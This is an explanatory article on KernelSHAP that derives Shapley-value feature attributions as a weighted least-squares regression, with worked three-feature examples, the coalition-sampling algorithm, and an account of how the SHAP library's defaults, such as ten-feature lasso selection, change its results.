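# KernelSHAP: estimating Shapley values by weighted least squares

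## What are Shapley values, and why do they have to be estimated?

KernelSHAP is an algorithm for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Given a model and an input, it estimates how much each feature of the input contributed to the model's output. These contributions are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP as part of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that also gave its name to a widely used Python library.

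### Attributing a single prediction

A feature attribution for a prediction gives each feature a number, which is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. The attribution is local, meaning that it applies to one input, and the same feature can get a different number for another input. For example, if a model estimates from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, a local attribution divides one person's score among the items in that person's record.

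Attributing a prediction to individual features is easy in a linear model. If the output is β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, then βᵢxᵢ is a reasonable attribution for feature i, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, although it implicitly assumes that the alternative to the observed xᵢ is zero. A neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees has no single parameter for each feature. A feature's effect may also depend on the other features, so there is no obvious way to measure its contribution without specifying what other information the model had.

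Shapley values deal with this by measuring what a feature adds to every set of the other features. A coalition is a subset S of the features that are treated as present; the rest count as missing. The value function v gives each coalition a number v(S), here the model's output when only the features in S are available. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so the missing features are typically replaced with values from a reference input or from rows of a dataset. If N is the full set of features, v(N) is the ordinary prediction and v(∅) is the output when every feature is missing. The attributions have to account for the difference, v(N) − v(∅).

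The vocabulary comes from game theory, where the players are usually people. Chen and colleagues describe a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S come to work on a given day. The marginal contribution of employee i to the group S is the extra profit when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The same definition applies to a model, with features in place of employees and the model's output in place of profit.

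### A game with three features

Take a model with three features and the following value function.

| Coalition S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 |
| {1} | 6 |
| {2} | 3 |
| {3} | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 15 |
| {1, 3} | 6 |
| {2, 3} | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 18 |

The prediction is 18 and the output with no features available is 0, so there are 18 units to divide among the features. Two quick methods fail to produce shares that sum to 18. Adding each feature alone to the empty coalition raises the output by 6, 3 and 0, which leaves half of the 18 unexplained. Removing each feature from the full set lowers the output by 15, 12 and 3, which sum to 30. Features 1 and 2 together produce an output of 15, which is 6 more than the sum of their separate contributions. The first method omits this surplus, while the second counts it twice by assigning all of it to each feature.

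Shapley's solution is to let the features arrive one at a time, in random order, and to record what each adds on arrival. In a later paper Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Three features have six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
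|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The Shapley values are therefore φ = (10, 7, 1). Each row sums to 18 because the contributions in any one order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages also sum to 18.

### The formula and its weights

Listing orders is wasteful, since many of them lead to the same marginal contribution. Feature 1 adds 15 in both orders where it comes last, whichever of the other two came first. Grouping the orders by the coalition S that feature i finds on arrival gives the usual formula, in which s is the number of features in S:

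φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The weight is the probability that a uniformly random order puts exactly the members of S before feature i. Of the n! orders, s!(n − s − 1)! do so, because the members of S can be arranged in s! ways before i and the remaining features in (n − s − 1)! ways after it. For three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one member and 1/3 when S holds both other features. Feature 1's Shapley value is then 6/3 + 12/6 + 6/6 + 15/3 = 10, as before.

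Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, write the same weight as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size s that exclude i. In this form, it is easier to see that every coalition size counts equally. One can average the marginal contributions within each size and then take the plain average of the n results. For feature 1, the averages by size are 6, 9 and 15, and their mean is 10. Individual coalitions can still have very different weights. With 30 features, the empty coalition has weight 1/30, while the more than 77 million coalitions of size 14 that exclude i have a combined weight of 1/30.

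Four properties together single out the Shapley values from all other ways of dividing the total:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

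Shapley listed only three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covered players who contribute nothing, according to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Feature 3 in the example is almost a null player. It adds nothing to ∅, {1} or {2}, but it adds 3 to {1, 2}.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines a proof that these properties allow only one answer. The proof uses the fact that any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of simple games, each worth a fixed amount when all members of some set T are present and zero otherwise. The example is the sum of four such games, worth 6 for having feature 1, 3 for having feature 2, a further 6 for having both, and a further 3 for having all three. In each simple game, features outside T are null players and get nothing, while features inside T are interchangeable and split the value equally.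 Additivity then requires summing each feature's shares across the games, so feature 1 gets 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, feature 2 gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and feature 3 gets 1, its third of the last game's value.

### The cost of an exact answer

The formula uses the value of every coalition, and n features have 2ⁿ coalitions. The three-feature game has 8, ten features have 1,024, twenty have about a million, and thirty have over a billion. Computing the attribution of just one feature still requires all 2ⁿ values, because the formula uses every coalition with that feature and every coalition without it. Once those values are computed, the attributions of all n features follow by arithmetic.

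Evaluating one coalition may take many model calls. A coalition evaluation is one computation of v(S), and a model call is one run of the model on one input. The two are the same when a single reference input, the baseline, supplies the missing values. More commonly, each row of a background dataset supplies the missing values in turn, while the present features keep their observed values, and the model's outputs are averaged. With B rows, one coalition evaluation then takes B model calls. Musco and Witter, like most who analyse KernelSHAP, count coalition evaluations, so their counts must be multiplied by B to get the number of model calls.

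With 10 features and 100 background rows, exact computation takes about 100,000 model calls. That is manageable for one prediction from a fast model but slow for a thousand. With 30 features and a single baseline, explaining one prediction would take more than twelve days at a millisecond per call. With 100 background rows, it would take about three and a half years.

Rules of thumb for when exact computation stops being practical vary. Sarpong and Commey put the general limit at about 20 features. The documentation of the SHAP library recommends its exact method for models with fewer than about 15 features whose values differ from the background. The manual of kernelshap, an R package, advises against going much beyond 10, because the model must produce a prediction for every pairing of a coalition with a background row. SHAP's *Exact explainer* orders the coalitions so that as few inputs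 as possible change from one to the next, which can save some model calls, but the number of coalitions still doubles with every added feature.

### Models with a shortcut, and models without one

For some kinds of model, Shapley values can be computed exactly without enumerating coalitions. In a linear model with a fixed baseline, feature i adds the same amount to every coalition, which is its coefficient times the difference between its observed and baseline values. The Shapley value is an average of these identical amounts, so it equals that amount and requires no sampling or sum over coalitions. Lundberg and Lee give the version for a background distribution with independent features, where the feature's mean replaces its baseline value.

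Decision trees allow a less obvious shortcut. The TreeSHAP algorithm works through the branches of each tree and tracks all coalitions at once, in time proportional to TLD² for T trees with L leaves and depth D, according to Sarpong and Commey. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) concerns deep trees with a background dataset. In that setting, the original method's running time grows with the product of the number of predictions to explain and the number of background rows; an earlier successor reduced the product to a sum. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) covers another family, "product games" and weighted sums of them, with a guaranteed bound on the error of every Shapley value.

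These shortcuts depend on the structure of the model, and there is good evidence that no general one exists. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. For linear regression, the average output follows directly from the average inputs. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve, which makes the problem #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The problem is also #P-hard for networks built from these S-shaped units.

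Computing exact Shapley values can be hard even with a single baseline, which removes the averaging over data. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved this for the neural networks they studied and for tree ensembles that output a class by voting. They also found polynomial-time algorithms for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that output a number, both with one baseline and with replacement values drawn from a distribution. The hardness results concern the worst case and exact answers, so they don't rule out good approximations.

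KernelSHAP is for models that have no usable structure, or whose structure the user cannot see. According to the SHAP documentation, it takes a background dataset and a function that returns predictions. The function can wrap a neural network or a remote service that returns only its outputs. Methods of this kind are called model-agnostic because they treat the model as a black box, using only the outputs they get by running it.

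Random sampling can still estimate the Shapley values of a black box, because each value is an average. The simplest approach draws some orders of arrival at random and averages each feature's marginal contributions over them. An estimate from a single order can be far off. In the three-feature game, the order 1, 2, 3 gives (6, 9, 3) and the order 3, 2, 1 gives (15, 3, 0), while the true values are (10, 7, 1). The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn.

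Before KernelSHAP, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had proposed a sampling method for explaining individual classifications. Lundberg and Lee describe that method as making a separate sampling estimate for each feature. KernelSHAP instead uses m coalition evaluations to estimate the Shapley values of all n features jointly, by fitting one weighted linear regression to the sampled values of v. Lundberg and Lee reported that it needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

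## Why is a Shapley value the answer to a weighted regression?

The regression behind KernelSHAP approximates the value function with an additive function. A value function can assign an unrelated number to each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. An additive function has only n + 1 parameters, a starting value β₀ and one coefficient βᵢ per feature, and its value for a coalition S is β₀ plus the coefficients of the features in S. Game theorists call a game of this form inessential because its players gain nothing by cooperating. Most games are not inessential, but Covert and Lee (2020) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP* that an additive approximation can still summarise each player's average contribution. With the right weights on the coalitions, the coefficients of the best approximation are exactly the Shapley values.

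### The weights and the constraint

The regression chooses β₁, …, βₙ to minimise

Σ over all S with 0 < s < n of k(s) · ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i ∈ S of βᵢ )²

subject to the efficiency constraint β₁ + … + βₙ = v(N) − v(∅). The weight k(s) depends only on the size s of the coalition:

k(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

This is the Shapley kernel, in which C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. Any error at either coalition would make the sum infinite, so the additive function must match v exactly at both. This gives β₀ = v(∅) at the empty coalition and the efficiency constraint at the full coalition. As Lundberg and Lee note, one can use these two conditions to eliminate two unknowns beforehand, which keeps infinite weights out of the computation.

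| Features n | Coalition size s | Coalitions of each size | Weight of each coalition | Combined weight of each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 or 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1 or 9 | 10 | 1/10 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 or 8 | 45 | 1/80 | 9/16 |
| 10 | 3 or 7 | 120 | 1/280 | 3/7 |
| 10 | 4 or 6 | 210 | 1/560 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 1/700 | 9/25 |

The weights are symmetric in coalition size and lowest for middle-sized coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. There are many more coalitions of five, but their combined weight is still about a third of that of the ten single-feature coalitions.

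The kernel is easier to understand in another form, which follows from rearranging the factorials:

k(s) = 1 / [ n · C(n − 2, s − 1) ]

Take any two features i and j. The number of coalitions of size s that contain i but not j is C(n − 2, s − 1), because the other s − 1 members must come from the remaining n − 2 features. So for each size, the coalitions that contain i but not j have a combined weight of exactly 1/n. The proof depends on this property. (Readers who consult Faigle and Grabisch (2018), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, will find the binomial coefficient itself printed as the weight. The Shapley value requires its reciprocal.)

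### The proof

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, write out a proof with Lagrange multipliers, and the one below follows the same route. Write Δ for v(N) − v(∅), the total to divide. For each feature i, let bᵢ be the weighted sum of the values of the coalitions that contain it:

bᵢ = Σ over all S ∋ i with s < n of k(s) · ( v(S) − v(∅) )

**The condition for a minimum.** The coefficients must sum to Δ, so the only possible changes are those that move some amount from one coefficient to another. At the minimum no such move can reduce the error, and the derivative of the error must therefore be the same for every coefficient. The derivative with respect to βᵢ is −2 times the weighted sum of the errors over all coalitions that contain i. Hence this weighted sum of errors has to be the same for every feature. Written out, the quantity

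bᵢ − Σ over j of Gᵢⱼ βⱼ

must not depend on i. Here G is the weighted Gram matrix of the regression, an n × n table whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the combined weight of the coalitions that contain both i and j.

**The Gram matrix.** Since the weights depend only on size, every off-diagonal entry of G is the same number c. A diagonal entry is the combined weight of all coalitions that contain i. It exceeds c by the weight of the coalitions that contain i but not j, which is 1/n for each of the n − 1 sizes. Therefore

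G = ((n − 1)/n) · I + c · J

where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of ones. With four features, the diagonal entries are 11/8 and the others 5/8, a difference of 3/4. The general formula for c is the sum of (s − 1)/(n(n − s)) over s from 2 to n − 1, but the answer does not depend on it. Multiplying J by β adds up the coefficients, and the constraint already fixes their sum at Δ. The term with c thus contributes cΔ to every feature alike.

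**The closed form.** What remains is that bᵢ − ((n − 1)/n) βᵢ must be the same for all i. So βᵢ equals n/(n − 1) times bᵢ, plus a constant that the efficiency constraint determines:

βᵢ = Δ/n + (n/(n − 1)) · ( bᵢ − b̄ )

where b̄ is the average of b₁, …, bₙ. Each feature starts with an equal share of the total and then gains or loses according to whether its coalitions have higher or lower values than those of the average feature.

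**Back to Shapley's formula.** A coalition S enters bᵢ only if it contains i, but it enters the sum of all the b's s times, once for each member. Collecting terms, the coefficient of v(S) in βᵢ is

- k(s)(n − s)/(n − 1) = (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! if S contains i,
- −k(s)s/(n − 1) = −s!(n − s − 1)!/n! if S does not contain i.

The positive coefficient is the weight Shapley's formula gives v(S) when i joins the other s − 1 members to form S. The negative coefficient is the weight it gives v(S) when i joins S. The remaining terms of the formula, v(N)/n and −v(∅)/n, come from Δ/n. The v(∅) terms in the b's cancel because the coefficients sum to zero over all coalitions of a given size. Therefore βᵢ = φᵢ.

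The Gram matrix also shows how much the weighted squared error grows when the coefficients are wrong. If another vector β satisfies the constraint, its error exceeds the minimum by exactly ((n − 1)/n) · ‖β − φ‖², because the differences βᵢ − φᵢ sum to zero and J therefore has no effect on them. The Shapley values are thus the only solution, and the increase in error depends on the distance between β and φ but not on the direction. Musco and Witter get 1/n in place of (n − 1)/n because they leave the factor n − 1 out of the kernel, which rescales all the weights equally and so does not change the solution.

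*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) gives a shorter argument. The Shapley values and the regression solution are both linear in v, so it is enough to compare them on games in which one coalition has the value 1 and all others have the value 0. The comparison also shows how a single evaluation of v affects the Shapley values. With three features, raising v({1, 2}) by 1 raises φ₁ and φ₂ by 1/6 each and lowers φ₃ by 1/3.

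### The three-feature game as a regression

The game from the previous section had Shapley values (10, 7, 1), found by averaging over the six orders of arrival. With n = 3, the kernel is 1/3 for coalitions of one and of two, so all six coalitions in the regression have equal weight. The sums are

- b₁ = (6 + 15 + 6)/3 = 9, from {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 3},
- b₂ = (3 + 15 + 3)/3 = 7, from {2}, {1, 2} and {2, 3},
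- b₃ = (0 + 6 + 3)/3 = 3, from {3}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

The average of 9, 7 and 3 is 19/3, the equal share Δ/n is 6, and n/(n − 1) is 3/2. The closed form gives 6 + (3/2)(9 − 19/3) = 10 for feature 1, 6 + (3/2)(7 − 19/3) = 7 for feature 2, and 6 + (3/2)(3 − 19/3) = 1 for feature 3.

The differences between the coefficients can also be computed directly from v. Coalitions that contain both of two features, or neither, cancel out of the difference, which leaves only the changes in value from replacing one feature with the other. Feature 1 alone is worth 3 more than feature 2 alone, and {1, 3} is worth 3 more than {2, 3}, so φ₁ − φ₂ is the average of 3 and 3, which is 3. Feature 2 alone is worth 3 more than feature 3 alone, and {1, 2} is worth 9 more than {1, 3}, so φ₂ − φ₃ is the average of 3 and 9, which is 6. These two differences and the total of 18 determine all three values.

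If we drop the efficiency constraint but keep β₀ = v(∅), the same regression gives (7.8, 4.8, −1.2). The differences between these coefficients are correct, but their sum is 11.4 instead of 18. Restoring the constraint adds a third of the missing 6.6, or 2.2, to each coefficient.

The exact regression still needs v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, so any savings have to come from fitting it to a sample of them.

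### From cooperative games to LIME

The regression is much older than SHAP. Game theorists arrived at it by studying the excess of a coalition, which is the difference between what the coalition is worth and what its members receive under a proposed division. Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues, in *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, describe the excess as a measure of the coalition's dissatisfaction. Some well-known solutions make the largest excess as small as possible, while least squares makes the excesses as even as possible over all coalitions. Dragan, in *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, credits M. Keane with posing and solving the weighted problem in 1968. Keane measured each excess from the average excess, but this doesn't change the solution, because subtracting one number from every excess changes all the bᵢ by the same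 amount and the closed form uses only their differences from the average.

According to Faigle and Grabisch, Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau solved the weighted regression in 1988 for positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and showed that one choice of weights gives the Shapley value. In *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*, Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998) studied the solutions for all such weights as one family, the least square values. They proved that, among division rules that are efficient, linear and symmetric, the least square values are the ones that satisfy a monotonicity axiom and that, in an additive game, give every player that player's own number. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) restates this theorem. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that equal weights without the constraints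 give Banzhaf values, which a later section discusses.

Lundberg and Lee came to the regression from machine learning and found the 1988 work while preparing their paper. They started from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had published in 2016. LIME describes an input by on-off switches. In a text, a switch keeps a word or sets its count to zero; in an image, it keeps a patch of pixels or replaces the patch with an average of its surroundings. LIME runs the model on many settings of the switches, then fits a linear function of the switches to the model's outputs, giving more weight to settings close to the original input. The fit usually includes a penalty that keeps the explanation simple, and the fitted coefficients are the explanation.

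A linear function of on–off switches is an additive function of coalition membership. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one such explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that its coefficients are the Shapley values. Local accuracy corresponds to the efficiency constraint. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the original input gets zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. LIME left open which error measure, weights and penalty to use, and its usual settings, chosen heuristically, do not return Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found that squared error, the Shapley kernel as the weights and no penalty do return them.

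A Shapley value is a difference between two averages, one over coalitions with the feature and one over coalitions without it. The average of a set of numbers is also the single value that fits them best by least squares. This suggests looking for weights that make a regression return Shapley values, though it doesn't determine what those weights are.

LIME's weights favour coalitions in which most features are present, because those are close to the input being explained. The Shapley kernel is instead symmetric, so a coalition with one feature present gets the same weight as a coalition with one feature missing. If we set aside coalitions with exactly half the features, half of the remaining weight goes to coalitions that are closer to the empty coalition than to the full input. Describing KernelSHAP as fitting a line to the model near the input is therefore misleading.

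Faigle and Grabisch proved that every linear rule for dividing a game's proceeds solves some least squares problem, so solving one doesn't by itself make the Shapley value special. Part of their proof is almost trivial, because the rule's output is the point at zero distance from itself. The Shapley regression is useful because its weights are known before v is evaluated, and because its only inputs are the values v(S), each of which helps determine all n coefficients.

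### Exact coefficients from a poor fit

In most uses of regression, a bad fit is a reason to distrust the coefficients. Here the coefficients are exact however badly the additive function fits. In the three-feature game it overestimates every coalition between the empty and the full one:

| Coalition S | v(S) | Sum of Shapley values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| {2} | 3 | 7 | −4 |
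| {3} | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| {1, 2} | 15 | 17 | −2 |
| {1, 3} | 6 | 11 | −5 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 8 | −5 |

The errors are large, but they balance as the proof requires. For each feature, the errors of the coalitions that contain it sum to −11. Adding 100 to the value of each single-feature coalition would make the fit much worse but leave the Shapley values unchanged, because b₁, b₂ and b₃ would rise equally.

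So the sum of the Shapley values of a group of features is not a prediction of what the model would output with only those features. In an example from a user study by Lundberg and Lee, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both symptoms, symmetry and efficiency give each symptom a Shapley value of 1, but the score with fever alone is 5. Fever's value of 1 is the average of its effect when added to no symptoms, which raises the score by 5, and its effect when added to a cough, which lowers the score by 3.

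Musco and Witter measured the quality of the fit for boosted-tree models on four datasets with 4 to 12 features. Their measure amounts to the weighted squared error left by the Shapley values, divided by the error they remove relative to an equal split, in which every feature gets Δ/n. The median ratio ranged from 0.14 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0.40 on census data. At 0.40, 29% of the equal split's error remains. For a quarter of the iris predictions, the ratio was about 0.99 or higher, so roughly half or more of the error remained. The three-feature game is slightly worse, with a ratio of 87/84, or 1.04.

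A poor fit distorts the coefficients only when the regression leaves out some of the coalitions, because the errors then no longer balance exactly. In games that Musco and Witter constructed to have a range of ratios, the sampled estimates became less accurate as the ratio rose.

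## How does KernelSHAP turn the regression into an algorithm?

KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions instead of all 2ⁿ. It needs the model, the input x to explain, a background dataset of B rows and a budget m. The textbook version has five steps:

1. Run the model on x to get v(N), and on the background rows to get their average output, v(∅). Their difference is Δ.
2. Draw m coalitions at random, with replacement, giving each coalition a probability proportional to its Shapley kernel. Leave out the empty and full coalitions, which step 1 has covered.
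3. Make B masked copies of x for each coalition, taking the missing features from a different background row in each copy.
4. Run the model on the masked copies and average the B outputs for each coalition. The average is v(S).
5. Fit an additive function to the values v(S) by least squares, with the coefficients constrained to sum to Δ. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

Step 4 usually takes most of the time, while step 5 is an ordinary regression with n coefficients.

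### Drawing the coalitions

Listing every coalition to sample from them would take exponential time. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes the usual alternative, which is to draw a coalition's size first and then its members. The probability of size s is proportional to the combined kernel weight of all coalitions of that size, k(s) · C(n, s), which simplifies to (n − 1)/(s(n − s)). Every set of s features is then equally likely. For ten features, the size probabilities are as follows.

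| Coalition size | Chance of drawing this size | Chance of drawing one particular coalition of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same for 9) | 19.6% | 1.96% |
| 2 (same for 8) | 11.0% | 0.25% |
| 3 (same for 7) | 8.4% | 0.070% |
| 4 (same for 6) | 7.4% | 0.035% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 0.028% |

Almost 40% of the draws have just one feature present or just one missing. There are only 20 such coalitions, so a sample of 100 draws repeats many of them. KernelSHAP needs to evaluate a repeated coalition only once, and can then weight it in the regression by the number of times it was drawn.

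Step 5 gives every draw the same weight because step 2 already draws coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel. The expected value of the average squared error over the draws is therefore the kernel-weighted average over all coalitions. Applying the kernel again in the regression would square it. With ten features, a coalition of one would then count 4,900 times as much as a coalition of five, instead of 70 times. A larger sample would not fix this, because the coefficients would converge to a different member of the family of least square values. Coalitions can be drawn with other probabilities as long as the regression weights correct for how those probabilities differ from the kernel.

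### Solving the regression

Covert and Lee give the solution in closed form. Let Â be the n × n matrix whose entry Âᵢⱼ is the share of draws that contain both i and j. Let b̂ᵢ be the sum of v(S) − v(∅) over the draws that contain i, divided by m. These are sample versions of the Gram matrix and the sums bᵢ from the exact regression, up to a common scale. Without the constraint, the coefficients would be u = Â⁻¹b̂. The constraint adds a correction in the direction w = Â⁻¹**1**, where **1** is the vector of ones:

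β̂ = u + w · (Δ − Σuᵢ) / Σwᵢ

In the exact regression, all entries of w are equal, so each feature gets the same correction. In a sample, the entries usually differ because some features happen to appear in more of the drawn coalitions than others.

Suppose that four draws from the three-feature game give {1}, {3}, {1, 2} and {1, 2}, with values 6, 0, 15 and 15, and that Δ is 18. The unconstrained coefficients are u = (6, 9, 0), which sum to 15. Here w = (0, 2, 4), so the missing 3 units go to features 2 and 3 in the ratio 1 to 2, and the estimate is (6, 10, 2). The true Shapley values are (10, 7, 1). If the regression counted {1, 2} only once, the estimate would be (6, 10.5, 1.5). Every KernelSHAP estimate sums to Δ, as both of these do, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate.

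The constraint leaves n − 1 free coefficients, so a sample needs at least n − 1 distinct coalitions for a unique solution, and more if some are redundant.

The solution is a matrix times the vector of values v(S), and the matrix depends only on which coalitions were drawn. Olsen and Jullum point out that, for the full regression, the matrix is the same for every input. Someone explaining a thousand predictions can draw one set of coalitions, compute the matrix once and reuse it for all of them, although each prediction still needs its own model calls.

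### What the SHAP library changes

The KernelExplainer class in the SHAP library replaces part of the random draw with enumeration. It goes through the coalition sizes in pairs, starting with the coalitions that have one feature present or one missing, then two present or two missing, and so on. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, state that a whole pair of sizes is included only if the remaining budget is large enough and the coalitions have enough kernel weight. The second condition is met when random sampling with the remaining budget would draw each of these coalitions at least once on average. At the first pair that fails either condition, the library switches to random draws from the remaining coalitions.

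Olsen and Jullum give an example with ten features and a budget of 100 evaluations. Each coalition of size 1 or 9 has a probability of 0.0196, so a budget of 52 is enough to include all 20 of them. That leaves 80 evaluations. Among the remaining coalitions, each one of size 2 or 8 has a probability of 0.00404, so including all of those would take a remaining budget of 248. The library therefore draws the other 80 at random from sizes 2 to 8. In the regression, the 20 enumerated coalitions have their exact kernel weights, which make up about 39% of the total. The sampled coalitions share the other 61% in proportion to how often each was drawn.

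The second condition can rule out a pair of sizes even when all its coalitions fit into the budget. Kelodjou and colleagues give the example of 15 features and a budget of 1,200. The library enumerates the 30 coalitions of size 1 or 14 and then the 210 of size 2 or 13, which leaves 960 evaluations. All 910 coalitions of size 3 or 12 would fit, but only about 250 of 960 random draws would fall on them, so the library spreads the 960 evaluations over sizes 3 to 12.

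The library also evaluates the complement of each coalition it draws, which usually reduces the error. Olsen and Jullum found that version 0.46.0 does not add complements for coalitions with exactly half the features, and they could not tell whether this was deliberate. They also found that it stops after drawing four times the remaining budget, counting duplicates, so it may evaluate fewer distinct coalitions than the user requested.

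The current SHAP documentation gives the default budget as 2n + 2,048. It describes this number as how many times the library re-evaluates the model, but the number counts coalitions. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the manual page for a wrapper around the library, describes it as a number of subsets. With 30 features and 100 background rows, the default is 2,108 coalitions, which require about 211,000 model calls. By the rule above, the library enumerates 60 of these coalitions and samples the other 2,048.

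For up to 11 features, the default budget is large enough to cover every coalition between the empty and the full one. *RelShap* (2026) notes that the algorithm then enumerates all of these coalitions instead of sampling. The regression is exact for the chosen background data if it keeps all the features.

A link function can also change the scale of the explanation. The attributions sum to a difference in the model's output under the default identity link, and to a difference in log-odds under the logit link. If the average output is a probability of 0.5 and the prediction is 0.9, the total is 0.4 on the first scale and ln 9, or about 2.2, on the second. Because the logit stretches differences near 0 and 1 more than differences near 0.5, it defines a new value function, whose Shapley values can rank the features differently. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a fix in version 0.47.0 (March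 2025) for errors with the logit link, so logit results from older versions are worth rechecking.

### The default limit of ten features

The library can also select features before it computes the final coefficients. It does this with the lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets small coefficients to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the others. The library therefore uses a debiased lasso, which applies the penalty only to choose the features and then computes their coefficients with a second, unpenalized regression. The user can fix the number of features, set the strength of the penalty, or have the library choose using AIC or BIC, criteria that balance goodness of fit against the number of coefficients.

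Since version 0.47.0, the library has selected ten features by default, so a model with 40 features gets at most ten nonzero attributions unless the user changes the setting. The earlier default, "auto", selected features by AIC only when the library had evaluated less than 20% of the coalitions. With the default budget, this never happened for models with up to 13 features. The current default applies to any model with more than ten features, even an 11-feature model for which the library has evaluated every coalition.

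The second regression keeps the efficiency constraint, so the selected features' values must add up to the same total as all the features' values did before. When the regression includes all coalitions, the error depends only on the distance from φ, as the previous section showed. The second regression therefore returns the vector closest to φ among those that have the right total and zeros for the dropped features. In this vector, each selected feature gets its own Shapley value plus an equal share of the sum of the dropped features' Shapley values. In the three-feature game, keeping features 1 and 2 changes (10, 7, 1) to (10.5, 7.5, 0).

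That change may be small, but it can be large when many features each matter a little. If twenty features each have a Shapley value of about 1, the default returns roughly 2 for ten of them and 0 for the other ten. A selected feature with a slightly negative Shapley value can get a positive estimate. A larger budget does not help, because the error comes from the selection, not from sampling.

After selection, the output therefore estimates the Shapley values only if the dropped features have Shapley values of zero. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the method to financial forecasts, makes the same point. Selection may stabilise a regression with too few coalitions, but it can also change the allocation. The choice of features may also depend on the random draw. Kelodjou and colleagues asked for four features on a dataset of dry beans and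 got different sets from identical runs.

Feature selection makes sense when the model uses only a few of its inputs, because it removes coefficients that contain only sampling noise. If more than ten features matter to the model, users who want Shapley values should ask for all n features.

### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee tested the algorithm on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. For each tree, they tracked one feature's attribution for one input as the number of model evaluations grew. They compared KernelSHAP with the earlier Shapley sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko and with the open-source version of LIME. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than the sampling method to reach a given accuracy, particularly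 with a penalty. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values, as expected from its weights.

This demonstration covered only two attributions, so it gives little evidence of how large the advantage is for other models. The plotted KernelSHAP estimates also used the debiased lasso. A tree that ignores 97 of its 100 features is close to the ideal case for feature selection, so part of the advantage there may come from the lasso penalty rather than the regression.

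Two further experiments concerned the usefulness of Shapley values more than the accuracy of the algorithm. In the first, Lundberg and Lee asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide credit in two small games. The first game, with 30 participants, was the sickness score from the previous section. In the second, with 52 participants, three men answered five, four and zero questions correctly, and together they earned one dollar for each correct answer of the highest scorer. Their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. The participants' most common answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a neural network. Games with two or three players are small enough to compute Shapley values without sampling coalitions.

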